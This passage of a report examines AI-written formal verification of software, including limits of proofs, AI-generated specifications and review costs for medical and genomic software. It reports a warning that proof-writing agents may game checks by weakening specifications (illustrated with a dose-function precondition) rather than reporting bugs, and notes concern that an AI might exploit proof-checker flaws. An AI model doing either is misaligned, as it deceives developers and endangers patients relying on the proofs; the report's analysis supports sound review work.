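Other teams have begun to fill this gap. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof, written by AI models with guidance from experts, about a complete x86 program running on Linux. x86 is harder to model than RISC-V, but a usable x86 model would apply to far more of the computers that hospitals and laboratories own.

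The proofs also do not cover whole libraries. A function that no fuzz test calls has no theorem, and a function that a test calls in only one way may fail when a real program calls it differently. The model allows only a single thread, so the proofs would not reveal concurrency bugs like those in genomic pipelines. It also assumes a fixed amount of memory and leaves out faulty hardware and libraries that the program loads while running.

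The 64 MB limit is more than enough for a web page or an image, but files of human DNA sequences are often tens of gigabytes. Some bugs appear only at that scale. The overflow Bloch found in binary search needed a list of about a billion items, which would not fit in 64 MB.

Most of the theorems also do not guarantee that the output is correct. If `average_quality` returned 0 for every record, its theorem would still hold, because the function would never crash. A laboratory that used the result to discard poor reads would discard every read.

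Errors of this kind are called logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) explains that they break a program's unwritten rules and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Of the four ways of using AI to find them that the paper tested, the simplest worked best. Many of the errors that worry doctors are logic bugs, including the doubled morphine dose in the VA's records, so a proof that the software cannot crash would not have helped with them.

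### A stronger result for compression software

The proof for one piece of software, the zlib code in the Linux kernel, covered more than crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that this code conforms to RFC 1950, the public document that defines the zlib format for compressed data. Compression suits this kind of proof because the correct output is exact and the format has hardly changed in 30 years.

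A separate project, lean-zip, proved a different property of its own zlib code, which is written in Lean. Simplified from the version on the blog kirancodes.me, the theorem is:

```
for every data smaller than 1 GB and every compression level:
    decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
```

This ensures that no data is lost between compressing and decompressing. But it would also hold for two functions that return their input unchanged, which would save no space and could not read a file from any other program. A proof that the code conforms to the published format rules out such functions.

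*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) describes using a Claude agent to fuzz lean-zip over a weekend. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the application's own code, but it found two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on. AI has not changed where bugs survive, since Fonseca and colleagues had found the same pattern in systems that people verified by hand.

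Genomics depends heavily on DEFLATE, the compression method inside zlib. BAM, the usual format for aligned reads, and most compressed files of raw reads use it in a slightly different wrapper. The proof about the Linux kernel doesn't cover the software that handles these files, because sequence alignment tools use other copies of zlib or faster replacements.

A verified decompressor for these files would be a good shared component, since thousands of laboratories could use it without writing any proofs. But the files already contain checksums, which let software detect most errors in the decompressed data, so the proof would add more protection against malicious files that exploit memory errors than against undetected changes to DNA sequence data.

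### Kleppmann's prediction

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (December 2025) expects AI to bring formal verification into the mainstream. He argues that for most systems, bugs are expected to cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, and that users rather than developers bear much of the cost of bugs. If AI makes proofs much cheaper, more software becomes worth verifying. AI-written code also increases the need for verification, because people would otherwise have to review all of it.

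He considers proofs an especially good task for language models because the checker rejects any invalid step and the model can try again. When he wrote, a specialist still had to guide the process. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes the same limit from experience with Claude Code, which could complete many complex steps alone but needed an expert to act as its project manager.

A year later, much of the prediction about cost has come true. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of software from Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Once people had approved the specification, the agents searched for the proofs without help. They produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean for the compiled code, which runs on Arm processors, the kind in most phones. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind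 Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proofs covered a test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library.

It is less clear that ordinary software companies have adopted verification. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) points to a large rise in internet searches for the subject, but searches measure curiosity rather than use. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that AI has already made verification mainstream, citing new companies and interest from well-known developers. It also puts Claude's proofs at a billion lines, while Smith and OpenNET report 180 million.

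In *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language*, Hansen (2026) doubts that better AI is enough. He argues that proofs will protect people only if working engineers know that verified code is possible, can ask for it, and can run it anywhere from a web browser to an embedded device. The last condition matters for medicine because embedded devices include drug pumps.

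Kleppmann expected the difficulty to move from proofs to specifications, but he thought writing a specification was much easier than writing a proof. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specifications, models and assumptions are now the bottleneck. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells expertise in all three, so their conclusion suits their business, but the studies they cite mostly support it.

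### How often AI-written specifications are wrong

A specification can pass every automatic check and still be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a test of systems that translate mathematics into Lean. One system received the deliberately false statement that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). It declared *x* a whole number in its translation, but no whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

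An AI system could make a less obvious mistake with the dose function from the start of this report. Suppose it struggles to prove the original faulty version and adds a precondition:

```
given + request <= limit
```

The proof now succeeds because the precondition assumes that the total never exceeds the limit, so the sum cannot overflow and the function has nothing to cap. Even a function that always returns `request` would pass. A nurse who types 30,000 instead of 3,000 breaks the precondition, so the proof does not protect the patient from that error.

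Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has a reason to weaken the specification in this way instead of reporting a bug. They cite three kinds of evidence on how often specifications go wrong:

| Task | Passed the automatic check | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| State graduate-level mathematics in Lean | 89.5% compiled | Only 60.5% had the intended meaning |
| Describe real distributed systems in TLA+ | Nearly 100% had valid syntax | Only about 46% conformance to the code |
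| Write specifications in Verus, a verifier for Rust | Not reported | Some accepted wrong outputs, rejected correct ones or omitted assumptions about inputs |

In the study in the first row, about a third of the statements that compiled had the wrong meaning. That study concerned mathematics, so it is only indirect evidence about software. The TLA+ result is more relevant. When researchers asked Claude to model how the database etcd keeps its servers in agreement, it returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm. That model passed every check but described little of how etcd actually works. A team that modeled its genomic pipeline this way could prove that leases work in theory and still miss the mistake in its own pipeline.

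These error rates probably overstate the risk in a careful project, because they measure what AI produces without an expert's corrections. Newer models may also do better. Even a much lower rate would matter for a drug pump, since one wrong precondition can make the whole proof useless.

### Who checks the specification

Anthropic and Theorem avoided much of this problem by starting from tests that programmers had already written and used. As a result, most of the theorems concerned only crashes and failed assertions. A manufacturer with good property-based tests could prove more than this, because a test that compares doses with a daily limit contains most of the specification for a proof.

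For Signal, people guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and the system accepted only proofs of the approved versions. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that someone has to trust. An expert reading 100 lines an hour would need 260 hours to review them, costing about $33,000 at the $1,000 a day used earlier. Other projects could reuse the processor model, so the next review should be shorter.

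Some projects have another AI agent do the review. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude translate functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean, line by line. Claude tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything, and a second agent had to approve the work. By November, the second agent had approved 4,071 functions, covering 16% of the interpreter. The project also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that could crash Python or corrupt its memory.

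Comparing the copy with the real program is the most convincing part of this method, because it doesn't depend on an AI system's opinion. Anthropic used a similar comparison for a small Python interpreter that Claude wrote and verified. On 1.7 million random programs, the interpreter matched standard Python 99.95% of the time, and the differences were known edge cases, according to OpenNET. But a match shows only that the copy is accurate, so if the original program gives the wrong dose, the copy will too.

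Approval by a second agent is weaker evidence. In the Verus study, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. A second model may also misunderstand a medical term in the same way as the first, for example by confusing a limit per calendar day with a limit over any 24 hours.

Simple checks can help a human reviewer. Asking the solver for one input that satisfies all the preconditions would have exposed the impossible assumption about *x*. It would not expose the bad precondition in the dose function, because ordinary requests satisfy it. To find that problem, the reviewer can delete the cap from the code and run the proof again, much as Ji did when looking for blind spots. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't require the cap. The reviewer should also check that the specification covers known dangerous cases, such as the request for 30,000.

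Keles wants people to name the properties they proved and what they had to trust, instead of calling software "formally verified". He also notes that experts now consider whether an AI system might have exploited a flaw in the proof checker, which Kleppmann had thought virtually impossible. Running a second, independent checker reduces that risk.

### Which costs fall

| Cost | Effect of AI |
|---|---|
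| Writing the proof | Falls sharply |
| Repairing the proof after a change | Should fall, but a project of a few weeks can't show by how much |
| Modeling a processor | Falls for each project, because many can share one model |
| Modeling a device or a patient | Changes little, because it needs measurements |
| Deciding what the software must do | Changes little, because users and experts have to agree |
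| Reviewing specifications and assumptions | Rises as AI produces more proofs |
| Preparing evidence for regulators | Changes little while they still expect the usual tests |

Proofs may need repair more often, because a proof about compiled code applies to one exact set of instructions, and even a new compiler version can require a new proof. If an AI system can redo the proof overnight and the specification stays the same, the main cost is computing.

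When a new feature changes the specification, people have to get involved again. Suppose AI cut the cost of the dosing core's proof from the $200,000 estimated earlier to $10,000. If an engineer then spent 20 days agreeing on the requirements with doctors, nurses and pharmacists, that would cost $20,000, twice as much as the proof.

AI also improves the methods that compete with proof. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) describes an agent that infers properties a program should have and tests them on generated inputs. The agent found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, which are widely used in science, and developers have fixed several of them. If AI-written tests catch most of the serious bugs for a few hundred dollars, fewer remain for a proof to prevent, so the falling price of proofs matters less.

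Attempting a proof can be a good way to find bugs, even if nobody finishes it. Tolmach and Klaus describe an Anthropic developer who asked Claude to formalize one of the company's software tools and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Each bug was real whether or not the formal model was accurate, because a developer can confirm a bug by running the program.

### Medical and scientific software

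None of these AI-written proofs concerned a medical device or software for analyzing biological data. The agent that tested NumPy, SciPy and Pandas came closest to scientific work, but it produced tests rather than proofs. In August 2026, a notice on Runtime Verification's *Correctness Is Not Optional* page announced a partnership with Assurea to improve the safety of software in medical devices and artificial organs. The notice shows commercial interest but provides no evidence about a device.

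Medical software often depends on general-purpose libraries, so it can benefit indirectly from these proofs. A hospital program that reads XML with libexpat is safer once it includes the repaired version, even if its developers don't know about the proof. Developers should install the fix promptly and check whether any theorem covers the functions they call and the processor they use.

The project was worthwhile for the libraries because the tests already existed, malicious files are a realistic threat, and the work fixed hundreds of bugs. A company that makes drug pumps could use the same method for code that reads network messages. For code that calculates doses, it should first have clinicians and engineers agree on the rule, then let AI write the proof, and have someone who did not write the specification look for flaws in it.
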